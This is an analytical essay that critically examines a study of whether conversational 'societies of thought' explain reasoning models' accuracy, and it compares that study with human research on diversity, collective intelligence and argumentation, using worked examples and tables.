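Steering involved one small model and one puzzle. For the advantage of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on the wider set of problems, Kim and colleagues rely on a structural equation model, a set of regressions in which the outcome of one can be an input to another. Leaving out the error terms, theirs is:

Social_k = λ_k R

Cog_c = φ_c R + Σ_k ψ_ck Social_k

Correct = β R + Σ_k δ_k Social_k + Σ_c θ_c Cog_c + β_L log(Len)

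R is 1 if a reasoning model wrote the trace and 0 if an instruction-tuned model did. Social_k is the count of one of eight social behaviours: the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of Bales's roles. Cog_c is the count of one of the four cognitive behaviours, Len is the length of the trace, and Correct is 1 for a right answer. The Greek letters represent the strengths of the links, estimated from the data.

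The statistical model divides the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy into pathways. The part that runs through a single social behaviour is λ_k × δ_k. For example, reasoning models' traces contain 4.013 more question-and-answer sequences than the other models' traces, and each sequence is associated with a 0.009 higher probability of a correct answer, which gives a product of 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. A second pathway runs from social behaviours through cognitive ones to accuracy, and a third runs through cognitive behaviours alone. The remainder, β, is the "direct" effect, which covers everything the statistical model doesn't measure.

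Multiplying out the authors' estimates gives the following contributions.

| Behaviour or role group | Extra instances per trace (λ) | Change in probability of a right answer per instance (δ) | Contribution (λ × δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 4.01 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Perspective shift | 3.27 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.76 | −0.006 | −0.017 |
| Reconciliation | 1.75 | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.002 |
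| Positive | 4.02 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Negative | 9.18 | −0.001 (not significant) | −0.009 |
| Ask | 3.28 | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.003 |
| Give | 46.81 | 0.000 (not significant) | about 0 |

Positive roles, which are mostly agreement, make the largest contribution, followed by questions and answers. Conflict and perspective shifts have small but statistically significant negative links with accuracy. In this analysis, social behaviours therefore account for part of the advantage, but competition between perspectives does not, although it is part of the study's definition of a society of thought.

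These links don't show that agreement helps or that conflict hurts. A model struggling with a problem will contradict itself more often and fail more often. Success can also produce positive language. After the steered model found its equation for 75, it wrote "Yes, that's it!" and "Perfect!", which count as positive in Bales's scheme because they express satisfaction. In a structural equation model, the researchers choose the direction of each arrow, and the analysis can't correct for a cause they haven't measured, such as how much chemistry the language model knows.

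Length is a problem here too. As written, the study's equations include length only in the one for accuracy, so the λ values include all the extra behaviours that come simply from writing more. This is why conflict has a λ of 2.76, even though DeepSeek-R1's excess of conflict over DeepSeek-V3 nearly vanished after adjustment for length.

#### The 20% and the 60%

The preprint's claim that social behaviours explain more than 20% of accuracy comes from this analysis. Kim and colleagues calculated the share by dividing the sum of the social pathways by the sum of all pathways. They report values of 0.07 for the pathway through social behaviours, 0.01 for the pathway from social through cognitive behaviours, and about zero for the pathway through cognitive behaviours alone.

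The study reports two different values for the direct effect. The text gives 0.06, with a total effect of 0.26, but 0.06 and the indirect effects of 0.07 and 0.01 add up to only 0.14. The table of estimates gives a direct effect of 0.253. With that value, the social share is 0.08 / 0.333, or about 24%, which agrees with the study's "more than 20%". With 0.06, it is 0.08 / 0.14, or about 57%.

The second result is close to the "over 60%" in Kim and colleagues' abstract on Google's publication page. The larger figure may therefore come from an earlier version of the analysis, with a smaller direct effect that remained in the preprint's text, though this is a guess based on rounded numbers. Either way, the percentage depends heavily on the direct effect's share of the advantage, which is about three quarters in the table. Both percentages are also shares of a statistical association, so neither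 measures how much accuracy the reasoning models would lose if they stopped writing in this style.

#### Pathways in the steering experiment

Kim and colleagues fitted another structural equation model to the steering results. They estimated a direct effect on accuracy of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066 through verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining, so the indirect effect is about 22% of the total. They take the direct effect as a sign that conversational features enable "more effective exploration of the solution space".

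This analysis has a sounder starting point because the experimenters chose which traces to steer. But they didn't control how much verification each trace contained, so the split between direct and indirect effects still rests on assumptions. The model also omits the four conversational behaviours. Its direct effect is the part of steering's effect that the cognitive behaviours don't explain, which could come from conversation, longer search or some other result of pushing the activations in that direction.

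### Training without a reward for conversation

If conversation helps, training that rewards only correct answers should make it more common. Kim and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown for 250 steps with the reward described earlier. Every ten steps, they measured its accuracy on 1,024 puzzles it hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%.

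Question-and-answer sequences rose first and fastest. Conflicts and perspective shifts then rose together, but the shifts began to decline after about step 160, when the model was reaching answers with fewer changes of approach. Verification rose more than any other cognitive behaviour, and as quickly as the question-and-answer sequences.

Reconciliation hardly rose. The authors take this to mean that the approaches competed and never formed an effective ensemble. The puzzle may be the reason, since an expression either equals the target or doesn't, and two wrong expressions leave nothing to reconcile. Countdown can show whether a model learns to reject bad attempts, but it is a poor test of whether the model can combine what is right in different perspectives, which is much of what people expect from a good discussion.

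The authors print a labelled trace from step 120, by which point, in their reading, two personas had appeared and showed by using the word "we" that they recognised "their collectivity". The numbers are 3, 56, 66 and 44, and the target is 14. The trace opens with four sums, each followed by a remark that the result isn't 14. In this passage, Gemini counted four each of question-and-answer sequences, perspective shifts, conflicts of perspectives and verifications.

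The same sentences therefore count as both conversational and cognitive behaviour. The two rise together during training, as they would if the model had learned only to try a sum, reject it and try another. The counts are also a poor measure of how varied the attempts are. The third, fifth and seventh sums all add 44, 56 and 66 and subtract 3, in a different order each time, and Gemini counted a new conflict for each. "We" is weak evidence of a group, too, because a single author often writes "we" in mathematics.

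The model never uses multiplication or division in this trace. After eight attempts, it suggests the puzzle may be impossible, though 44 − (66 − 56) × 3 = 14 solves it.

The rise in conversational labels still matters, because reinforcement learning made a small base model more inclined to question and reject its own results without rewarding it for doing so. But conversational wording could have spread either because it helps or because it accompanies another habit that does. To find out which, researchers could penalise conversational wording during training without penalising checking and backtracking. If accuracy rose just as fast, the wording would be unnecessary.

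### Dialogues against monologues

The fine-tuning experiment comes closest to a direct test. Kim and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct write 3,600 dialogues about Countdown puzzles, with two, three or four characters each. They kept 600 that reached the right answer, 500 for training and 100 for validation. They also generated monologues with right answers for the same 600 puzzles. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the dialogues and another on the monologues, then trained both with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

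| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

This is the best evidence in the study that something about dialogue helps. Both copies saw the same puzzles and the same answers, and the result appeared in models from two companies. Length is a weaker objection here than in the steering experiment, because the researchers capped each response at 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning. For Llama, they also merged the characters' contributions into a single block of reasoning, which is closer to a natural trace, and the advantage was larger.

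How long the advantage lasts is less certain. According to the paper's main text, the models trained on dialogues "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", but according to a figure caption, both kinds of model "eventually converge". Training on dialogues sped up Qwen's learning, but the two Qwen curves end at almost the same accuracy. The two Llama curves stay apart.

Another problem is that the sample dialogues teach error correction, which the matching monologues don't show. In the sample dialogue for 25, 30, 3 and 4, the characters get 30 − 25 = 5, multiply by 4 to reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight from 5 to 8 to 32 and confirms the result. In a printed pair of examples on number theory, one character wrongly claims that 2 and 7 share a factor and the other corrects the mistake, while the monologue contains no mistake.

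The instructions for generating the examples encouraged this. For the dialogues, the authors told the model writing them that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning". For the monologues, they asked only for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A model about to learn Countdown by trial and error would benefit from seeing how to recover from a failed attempt, whether the example had one character or four.

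Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement, but their experiment can't separate the effect of conversation from that of practice in correcting errors. It lacks a comparison with monologues that contain the same mistakes, in which one voice writes that 5 × 4 is only 20 and goes back to add the 3. If such monologues worked as well as the dialogues, the habits that Gandhi and colleagues described would explain the benefit, but if the dialogues still did better, the case for conversation would be much stronger.

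#### Transfer to another task

The "societies of thought" study also tested whether the benefit extends to a different kind of problem. Models fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues were then trained to judge 23,299 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as true, half true or false. Early in this training, they improved faster than models that had not been fine-tuned.

Practice with arithmetic helped the model fact-check political claims, but this test had no monologue group. On Countdown, models fine-tuned on monologues also learned faster than models with no fine-tuning, so worked examples of any kind might have improved the fact-checking, perhaps by teaching the model to reason in an orderly way before answering.

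The comparison also varies between versions of the paper. In the preprint's abstract, dialogue training beats both the base model and monologue training. In the abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim and colleagues claim an improvement only over base models. On Google's page, they compare dialogues with "answer-only training". In the preprint's discussion, they still conclude that the benefit doesn't come from the examples being correct, but they can't show this with dialogues that were all correct.

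### Self-correction and accuracy in other studies

If conversational self-correction generally caused good answers, one might expect correct traces to contain more of it than incorrect ones. Two studies from the summer of 2026 looked for such differences.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong answers on two reasoning tasks, adjusting for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. The density of self-corrections was not significantly linked to correctness on either task (p = 0.15 and p = 0.16). On one task, wrong answers had about 0.4 more hedging words, such as "maybe", per thousand characters than right answers. There was no clear difference on the other task.

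*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy falls steadily as traces get longer. Hard problems tend to produce long traces, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the extra text lowers accuracy. But among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection: circular rephrasing, doubts that come before a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, unresolved contradictions, and repeated checks that rarely catch an error. The paper proposes discouraging reflection that leads to wrong answers while preserving the kind that corrects mistakes.

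These findings fit the small negative links for conflict and perspective shifts in Kim and colleagues' statistical model. They are also correlations, and a language model may well produce more self-questioning because its reasoning is already going wrong. Still, they make it unlikely that the amount of self-questioning is what matters. An objection helps when it catches a real error, but a count of objections also includes cases like "Wait, let me check that again" after a sum that was already right.

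A separate question is whether a trace contributes to the answer at all. In the experiments described earlier, irrelevant traces and even strings of dots sometimes worked as well as readable reasoning. Strong performance doesn't settle the question either, since models can become very capable while researchers still disagree about what the written steps do. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on surprisingly simple problems, and such models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

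The written steps probably do matter in Countdown, because the steered model's final answer repeats an equation it had just written out and checked. But this applies to the sums more than to the "Wait" between them. The word might still help by making another attempt more likely. Researchers could test this by editing unfinished traces to remove the conversational phrases but keep the sums, and then letting the model continue. If it stopped searching sooner, the phrases would have a function, but it would be closer to reminding the model to keep searching than to holding a debate.

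### A stronger causal claim

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which appeared two months after the preprint and shares two of its authors, makes a bolder claim. It says that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks", and that the study demonstrated this by "explicitly priming and amplifying multi-party conversation", meaning the fine-tuning and steering experiments.

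The experiments don't show that the conversational form causes better answers in general. Evans and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as the models whose advantage needs explaining, but they didn't steer or retrain either one. Only the structural equation model addresses the large models' advantage, and it can't establish causation. Even taken at face value, its table attributes about three quarters of the advantage to the direct effect.

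A narrower causal claim about small models is reasonable. Pushing a small model towards expressions of surprise made it much better at Countdown, and starting from dialogues helped small models learn the puzzle faster than starting from error-free monologues. But in both cases the conversational form came with more checking and more recovery from mistakes, and the study never varied them separately. Supporting the wider claim would require suppressing conversational wording in DeepSeek-R1 without changing its checking or token budget, and showing that its lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks.

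## Diversity: when varied groups outperform able individuals

Kim and colleagues compare reasoning traces with collective intelligence in human groups. The term "collective intelligence" covers several effects. A crowd can average out its members' errors. A team can find a solution that none of its members would have found alone. Some groups may be better than others at almost any task, as some people are. These effects have different causes, so a trace could resemble one without resembling the others.

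### Averaging estimates

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, is closely associated with a formula known as the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i guesses s_i, and the average guess is c. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ_i (s_i − θ)² − (1/n) Σ_i (s_i − c)²

The left side is the squared error of the average guess. On the right, the first term is the average of the individual squared errors, and the second is the variance of the guesses, which measures diversity.

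If three people guess 40, 60 and 80 and the true value is 70, the average guess is 60 and its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The guesses lie 20, 0 and 20 away from their own average, so their variance is 266.7. The formula gives

100 = 366.7 − 266.7

To prove the formula, we split each person's error into (s_i − c) + (c − θ). When we square and average these errors, the cross term vanishes because the deviations from c add up to zero. The formula therefore holds for any set of guesses, however bad.

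Since variance is never negative, the squared error of the average guess can't be larger than the members' average squared error. But the average guess may be no more accurate than the best member's. In the example, the average is off by 10, and so are the people who guessed 60 and 80.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the two terms on the right aren't independent, so more diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error. Changing the guesses to raise their variance usually changes the individual errors too. If the person who guessed 40 had guessed 10, the variance would rise from 266.7 to 866.7 and the squared error of the average would rise from 100 to 400. If the person who guessed 80 had guessed 110, the variance would also be 866.7, but the average would be exactly 70, the true value. Diversity helps here when errors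 fall on both sides of the truth, but people who share a misconception can disagree widely and still all guess too low.

A reasoning trace doesn't usually work like this. A model could estimate a quantity in several ways and average the results within one trace, but most of the problems in the "societies of thought" study don't have answers that can be averaged. In Countdown, for example, a model can't average two wrong expressions to get a right one. The nearest equivalent is self-consistency, in which researchers sample several separate answers from a model and take the most common one. This method combines many traces, so it can't explain what happens within one.

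### Searching for a solution

Diversity can also benefit problem solving in a way that Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes to "superadditivity", meaning that a combination of tools can achieve more than the tools would separately. Lu Hong and Page turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They called its main result "diversity trumps ability".

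In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and the aim is to find the most valuable one. A solver has a way of representing the solutions and a rule, called a heuristic, for choosing which solutions to check next. (Hong and Page call the representation a "perspective", but it differs from the perspectives that Gemini identified in traces.) The solver moves whenever it finds a better solution and stops at a local optimum, a solution that its method can't improve. A group stops only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member.

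An example from Romaniega shows how this helps. It has four solutions and three solvers, and the table gives the solution each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, reaching an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, while the others reach 0.6875. But if Solver 1 starts at a, it moves to b and gets stuck, and a second copy of Solver 1 would get stuck there too. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and then Solver 1 can move from c to d. The pair reaches the best solution from every starting point.

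Even the two weaker solvers do better together than Solver 1. Solver 3 can move from a to b and Solver 2 from b to c, so the pair averages 0.8125. Romaniega is therefore mistaken, by the paper's own measure, to use this example to argue that a group can't outperform Solver 1 without including it.

#### The simulation

Hong and Page tested the idea on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, so there were 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) looks 1 point ahead, then 4, then 11, moving whenever the new point has a higher value, and repeats the list until none of the three steps helps. In a group, the solvers took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped.

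The researchers compared the solvers with the highest individual scores to solvers chosen at random. They measured diversity as the share of positions where two lists had different step sizes. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Group size | Largest step | Score of best solvers | Score of random solvers | Diversity of best | Diversity of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
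| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The result is easy to reproduce. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran the simulation on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers lost because their methods overlapped. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and they had only five different step sizes among them, so any point that those five steps couldn't improve would trap the whole team. Nine random solvers would have about eleven of the twelve step sizes among them.

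In the simulation, however, choosing a diverse group over the best solvers meant giving up little individual ability. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. No solver was much stronger than the rest, although *The Logic of Diversity* describes the finding as many weak heuristics outperforming a very strong one.

#### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as an explanation of the simulation. Its assumptions are:

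- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and running the same solver twice achieves no more than running it once.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver moves away from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- The group's members come from random draws that can pick the same solver repeatedly, and every solver has some chance of selection.

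Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group of the best N₁ solvers from N random draws.

The proof has two parts. If each draw has at least a probability m of picking any given solver, then the chance that n random solvers are all stuck at one particular solution short of the best is at most

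(1 − m)ⁿ

This approaches zero as n grows. Because the number of solutions is finite, the chance of getting stuck anywhere short of the best also approaches zero, and a large enough random group will reach the best solution. If N is very large, the single best solver will appear more than N₁ times, so the "best N₁ solvers" will all be copies of it. A group of copies does no better than that solver alone, which sometimes fails to find the best solution.

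### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The original version allowed two solutions to have the same value. Suppose b and c are equally good, one solver moves from b to c, and another moves from c to b. Each solution then has a solver that moves away from it, as the theorem requires, but the group can go back and forth without improving. The theorem also needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

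Thompson wrote that the corrected theorem compares a group containing every solver with many copies of one solver. She illustrated this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six faces, since the chance of missing any particular one is (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. Ten thousand throws will produce the best solver's face far more than fifty times. Under the theorem, fifty solvers that include all six types therefore beat fifty copies of the best one. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire fifty copies of one person. Two equally skilled people painting a house will also divide up the walls, whereas two copies of a solver would paint the same one.

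Thompson also showed that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation. On a random ring with steps of up to 20 points, every solver gets stuck at the second-best point unless the best point is within the next 20 points. That happens about 1% of the time, so the theorem's assumptions fail on nearly every ring.

She reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, since random methods often work well in computing. To test this, she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

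According to Grim and colleagues, Page replied in 2015 that the problem of tied values is easy to fix, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Grim and colleagues answered the argument about randomness. The original diversity score treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both lists contain the same steps. When they instead built groups to cover as many different step sizes as possible, those groups clearly outperformed random ones.

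Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing, because almost everything interesting about the theorem is in its assumptions. The simulation result still stands, and the later work explains it better, by attributing a group's success to the range of methods its members can try between them.

#### When ability wins

It is unclear how far the simulation applies to real problems. Its rings are random, so a solver's score on one does not predict its score on the next, and Grim and colleagues therefore describe the best solvers as the luckiest. Real expertise, by contrast, carries over to new problems of the same kind.

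The researchers then made the rings smoother by setting random values at intervals and drawing straight lines between them, so that nearby solutions had similar values. With steps of up to 12, the best solvers overtook the random groups once the average interval exceeded about 4 points. Their lead was small but consistent, at 0.760 against 0.756 for an interval of 6. Success on one smoother ring also began to predict success on another. The random groups regained the lead when the researchers widened the range of steps to roughly three times the interval or more.

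Romaniega changed a different assumption of the original model, that every solver recognises an improvement and never makes a solution worse. In Romaniega's version, one member of the varied group could make one solution worse, and the group stopped whenever two members kept reversing each other. The varied group then sometimes failed, while the able group always reached the best solution. This theorem is about as contrived as the original, and for every imperfect solution, its able group still has a member who can improve it. But it shows how much the benefit of diversity depends on reliable judgement about which solution is better.

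*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that the Hong and Page models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research beyond these models as showing that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, and ability matters more when they solve difficult technical or mathematical problems. Reasoning models show much of their advantage on such technical and mathematical problems.

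### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. In a 2010 paper that Kim and colleagues cite, *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave small groups a range of tasks and reported that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A group's general ability was only weakly related to its members' intelligence. It was more closely related to their social sensitivity (how well they read other people's feelings) and to how evenly they shared the talking.

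Critics have since argued that the members' own intelligence explains most of the differences between groups, or that the statistical evidence for a single factor is weak. A later meta-analysis co-authored by Woolley again supported the factor.

Even if the factor is real, it is unclear what it would mean for a single trace. Researchers measure it by giving the same group many tasks, but the perspectives in a trace exist for only one problem. In the sentence-rewriting trace, for example, Gemini found seven perspectives, including a "creative ideator" and a "semantic fidelity checker". If we treat the whole model as the group, the factor would be its general ability across tasks, which benchmarks already measure.

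The factor's correlates are also hard to apply to reasoning traces. Social sensitivity helps people because they can't see one another's thoughts, whereas every perspective in a trace can draw on all the text before it. Turn-taking would be easier to study. Gemini assigned each part of a trace to a perspective, so Kim and colleagues could have calculated how evenly the perspectives shared the text and whether this predicted correct answers. They instead measured whether certain pairs of roles appeared in the same trace.

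### The match with human teams

Kim and colleagues make a more specific comparison using personality. They cite Barrick and colleagues' 1998 paper on personality and ability in work teams and Mello and Rentsch's 2015 paper on cognitive diversity in teams. They say this research suggests that teams do better when members vary in extraversion and neuroticism, and worse when they vary in conscientiousness. The table compares that pattern with results from the reasoning models. The numbers measure how much more personality scores vary within a reasoning model's trace than within its instruction-tuned partner's, after adjusting for the number of perspectives.

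| Trait | Effect of variation in human teams, as Kim and colleagues describe it | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Helps | 0.103 | 0.253 |
| Neuroticism | Helps | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| Conscientiousness | Hurts | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Agreeableness | Not stated | 0.297 | 0.490 |
| Openness | Not stated | 0.110 | 0.268 |

All three signs match, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The reasoning models' perspectives vary more on four of the five traits, so the match depends mostly on conscientiousness being the exception. If each trait were equally likely to be the exception, it would be conscientiousness one time in five. The second pair of models adds little independent support, because the same judge filled in the same questionnaire for both pairs. The questionnaire's wording may also have produced the exception, as noted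 earlier.

The individual examples don't follow the pattern well. In the chemistry trace, conscientiousness scores vary more than extraversion scores (standard deviations of 1.11 and 0.73). In the training experiment, Kim and colleagues describe one perspective at step 120 as methodical and high in conscientiousness, and the other as more exploratory. They treat this division as progress, although by their account of the research, such a division should make a human team do worse.

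The argument also has a gap. Research on teams relates differences between members to how well the team performs. Kim and colleagues show that better models have more varied perspectives, but these models differ in many other ways from the ones they are compared with. A closer parallel would be to compare several traces by one model on the same problem and test whether the more varied ones were more often right. The study's statistical model of accuracy includes conversational and cognitive behaviours but not the diversity scores.

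The reasons personality matters in a team may not apply to a trace. A careless colleague can leave work to others or cause resentment, but one model writes every part of a trace, so a "pragmatist" with a low conscientiousness score can't do either.

### Why search fits a trace best

Of the three ideas, search could most plausibly happen within a single trace. A model working on Countdown tries expressions until one works and discards the others. This would also explain why accuracy rose in the training experiment while reconciliation hardly did, since a search needs only one contribution to succeed and doesn't have to combine them as averaging does.

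The Hong and Page model doesn't require separate people, either. Two solvers working together with the step lists (1, 4, 11) and (2, 5, 7) would get stuck at exactly the same points as a single solver with all six steps. The group has an advantage only because the model limits each solver to three steps. A language model already knows many methods, and its limitation may be that it keeps using the one it started with. A phrase such as "Another idea" could then have the same effect as handing the problem to a colleague.

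On this account, the next attempt should matter because it uses a different method. Hong and Page separated differences in people's identities from "functional diversity", or differences in how people represent and attack a problem, and their result concerns only functional diversity. The personality scores in the "societies of thought" study don't measure this. The expertise scores come closer, but they compare descriptions of the perspectives and don't record which methods the model tried.

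In the trace from step 120 of the training experiment, Gemini labelled several shifts and conflicts, but the model never tried the multiplication it needed. In Hong and Page's terms, this resembles a team of solvers who all use the same few steps and get stuck in the same place. Changing the method once would have helped more than adding voices that used the old one.

Search also depends on recognising a better answer, which is easy in Countdown but harder in a chemistry problem, where an objection may itself be wrong. In some of the wrong traces examined in *Know When to Stop*, doubts came before a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The original Hong and Page model rules out such switches by assumption.

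Even where search is the right description, a single chain of attempts may not be the best way to organise it. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains as Methods* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared chains of people who each built on the previous person's solution with groups who worked separately and then had their best solution selected. Which did better depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity. A trace is closer to the chain, since each attempt follows from the text before it and can inherit its mistakes.

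Researchers could test the search explanation by classifying the methods a model tries, such as different operations in Countdown or different reaction mechanisms in chemistry. They could then compare traces with the same number of attempts on the same problem. If traces with more distinct methods reached the correct answer more often, regardless of their personality scores, Hong and Page's kind of diversity would explain at least part of the benefit.

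## Argument and dissent: when group discussion corrects errors

Hong and Page's solvers always recognise a better answer, but real people often don't, especially when the worse answer is their own. Some psychologists think people need others to point out the flaws in their answers. Kim and colleagues draw on this work, citing research on how groups exchange arguments, share confidence and benefit from "authentic dissent".

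### The argumentative theory

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. They use "reasoning" narrowly, for cases where someone is aware of the reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Most other inference, in their view, is unconscious. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers can sometimes gain by misleading their listeners.
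2. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust the speaker and by checking whether the message fits what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance.
3. A vigilant listener may reject a message that is true and useful. The speaker can get round this by starting from premises the listener accepts and showing that the conclusion follows from them.
4. Reasoning evolved because it lets people produce such arguments and evaluate the ones they hear.
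5. People producing arguments are trying to convince, so they look for support for their own side. People evaluating arguments are trying not to be misled, so they are more demanding.

On this account, we should expect someone preparing a case to show confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that one is right. In *The Enigma of Reason*, the 2017 book that Kim and colleagues cite, Mercier and Sperber add that people are lazy about producing reasons. A speaker can save effort by offering a weak reason and improving it only if someone objects. When a person thinks alone, nobody objects and the weak reason stands. When people disagree, each looks for arguments for their own side and the others check them.

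The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved this way, but argues that people then came to use it for reflective thought and for decisions with serious consequences. Mercier and Sperber had allowed for other uses. They compare reasoning to feet, which are good for both running and walking but are better shaped for walking, so walking is their main function. They agree that reasoning sometimes corrects a mistaken intuition, but say that it more often finds excuses for one. The two sides disagree mostly about how much people achieve by reasoning alone, and the same question matters for a model that works alone.

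One can also object that if arguments work so well, scholars should by now have argued their way to accepting the theory. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that they are "hopeful" this will happen. They admit that they cannot fully explain the success of rival theories, but suggest that people underestimate how effective exchanging arguments can be. This may explain it, though a critic could say much the same about any unpopular theory.

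The theory's distinction between producing reasons and judging them might apply to a language model. The evolutionary part doesn't, because a language model didn't evolve to persuade anyone.

### How arguments spread a right answer

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

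The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its other side could break the rule.

In 1998, Moshman and Geil had people discuss this task in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that 70% to 80% of participants then solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. A group is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the task alone, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If each of five people has a 10% chance of solving the task, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a 20% chance each, it is 67%. Even if every solver convinced the rest of the group, the success rate would be somewhat lower than Moshman and Geil found,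 so some groups probably worked out the answer together.

Groups could also succeed for a less impressive reason. If people with the right answer tend to be more confident, the others may simply follow confidence. To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave people a single written argument against their answer, with no sign of how sure its author was. The arguments came from earlier participants. One of the problems was:

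Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

The answer is yes whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because the problem doesn't state whether Linda is married.

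| Test | Wrong at first, changed to the right answer | Right at first, changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three short arithmetic problems, 42 students | 18 of 40 cases | 0 of 35 cases |
| Marriage problem, one selected argument for each side | 65 of 166 people | 0 of 19 people |
| Marriage problem, arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 people | 0 of 20 people |

People who were very confident in a wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds as less confident people (42% and 36% on the marriage problem with selected arguments). The argument's wording didn't explain its success either. When the researchers changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, the same argument for "yes" persuaded only one person in 26.

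They then had students solve the marriage problem alone and discuss it in groups of three to five. In the 22 groups they analysed, correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved the problem alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer, although in four of them that member was not the most confident. Three of the other eleven groups also found the answer, so discussion could produce a new solution, though it more often spread one that a member had already found.

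Trouche and colleagues chose problems that a short argument can settle, so that arguments were likely to prevail. Confidence matters more on other problems. They cite a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which 7 of 12 pairs adopted a wrong answer to an easy mathematics problem when the more confident member held it. Trouche and colleagues found something similar when they tested 151 ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer. On a third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 did. The children who had solved it gave good reasons, but may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

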